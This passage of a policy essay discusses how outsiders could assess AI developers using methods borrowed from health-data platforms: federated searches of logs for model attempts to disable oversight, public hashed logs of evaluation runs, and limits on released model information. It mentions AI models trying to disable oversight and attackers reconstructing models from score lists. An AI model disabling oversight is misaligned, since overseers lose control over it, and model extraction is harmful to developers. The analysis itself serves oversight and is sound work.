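Outsiders could use the same method, federated analysis, to study several AI developers at once while each keeps its transcripts private. Suppose three developers run the same search on their internal logs, covering one, two and three million sessions, and none finds an attempt to disable oversight. By the rule of three, the combined upper limit is about one attempt in two million sessions, whereas the smallest developer's logs alone would give a limit of about three in a million. But the combined figure is an average over all the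 sessions, and one developer's model could have a higher rate. The figure also assumes that the search detects every attempt and that each developer ran it on complete logs. Federated analysis wouldn't verify the second assumption.

### Public logs

OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records in England, also runs researchers' code where the data is held, and it publishes a log of all the code it runs. A researcher who tries 20 versions of an analysis and publishes the most striking one leaves a public record of the other 19. The researcher has to expect questions about the extra runs, though there may be good reasons for them, such as fixing a bug, and the record doesn't show which version was right.

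An equivalent log for AI evaluations would deter outside researchers from reporting only their most alarming result, and developers from publicising only the most reassuring one. Publishing the test code immediately could spoil the test, because developers might train on the code. The log could instead show a hash of the code and the time of the run, and reveal the code later.

The log would be a weaker check on developers than on health researchers. Researchers who have no copy of the patients' records have to use the platform, so their runs appear in the log. But a developer that already has a test's questions can rehearse the test privately, and the log won't include those runs. Outsiders could ask for the developer's internal records of test runs, though they would need evidence that those records were complete.

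### One person among many and one set of weights

As in the beacon attacks, answers about an AI model that look harmless can add up. For example, an attacker can reconstruct part of a model from many lists of scores. A developer that limits each evaluator separately could still reveal too much if two evaluators combine their results, so it should keep one running total of what it has released about a model, including through the public API.

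Some methods that protect genomic data don't carry over to model weights. Adding noise or reporting only on large groups can hide one participant's genome while barely changing the average. But an outsider studying how a particular model represents deception needs information about that model rather than an average across many models, and noise that hid the model's properties would also obscure the finding.

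Limits on output size, however, protect model weights better than health records. Someone who smuggled out a thousandth of UK Biobank would have the complete records of 500 people, but a thousandth of a model's weights isn't enough to run the model. A small secret such as the model's architecture may still be valuable.

Leaked genomes and leaked weights also do harm for different lengths of time. A participant can't replace a leaked genome, and it reveals something about their relatives too. Weights lose some commercial value when better models appear, but a leaked model that can help people make weapons remains dangerous, and its developer can't withdraw it.

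AI developers have an advantage over UK Biobank because they have far fewer outside users. Six METR staff at Anthropic or six Apollo Research staff at OpenAI would not need 80 people to check their results. Manual review could work well for groups of this size if the reviewers understood interpretability and weren't also responsible for the model being examined. It would be too slow if developers gave hundreds of academics access, so they would need to test automated checks before then. Developers should also agree with assessors in advance on how they will respond to a leak. UK Biobank's closure interrupted thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong, and a developer with a similar rule could halt every outside assessment because of one person's mistake.
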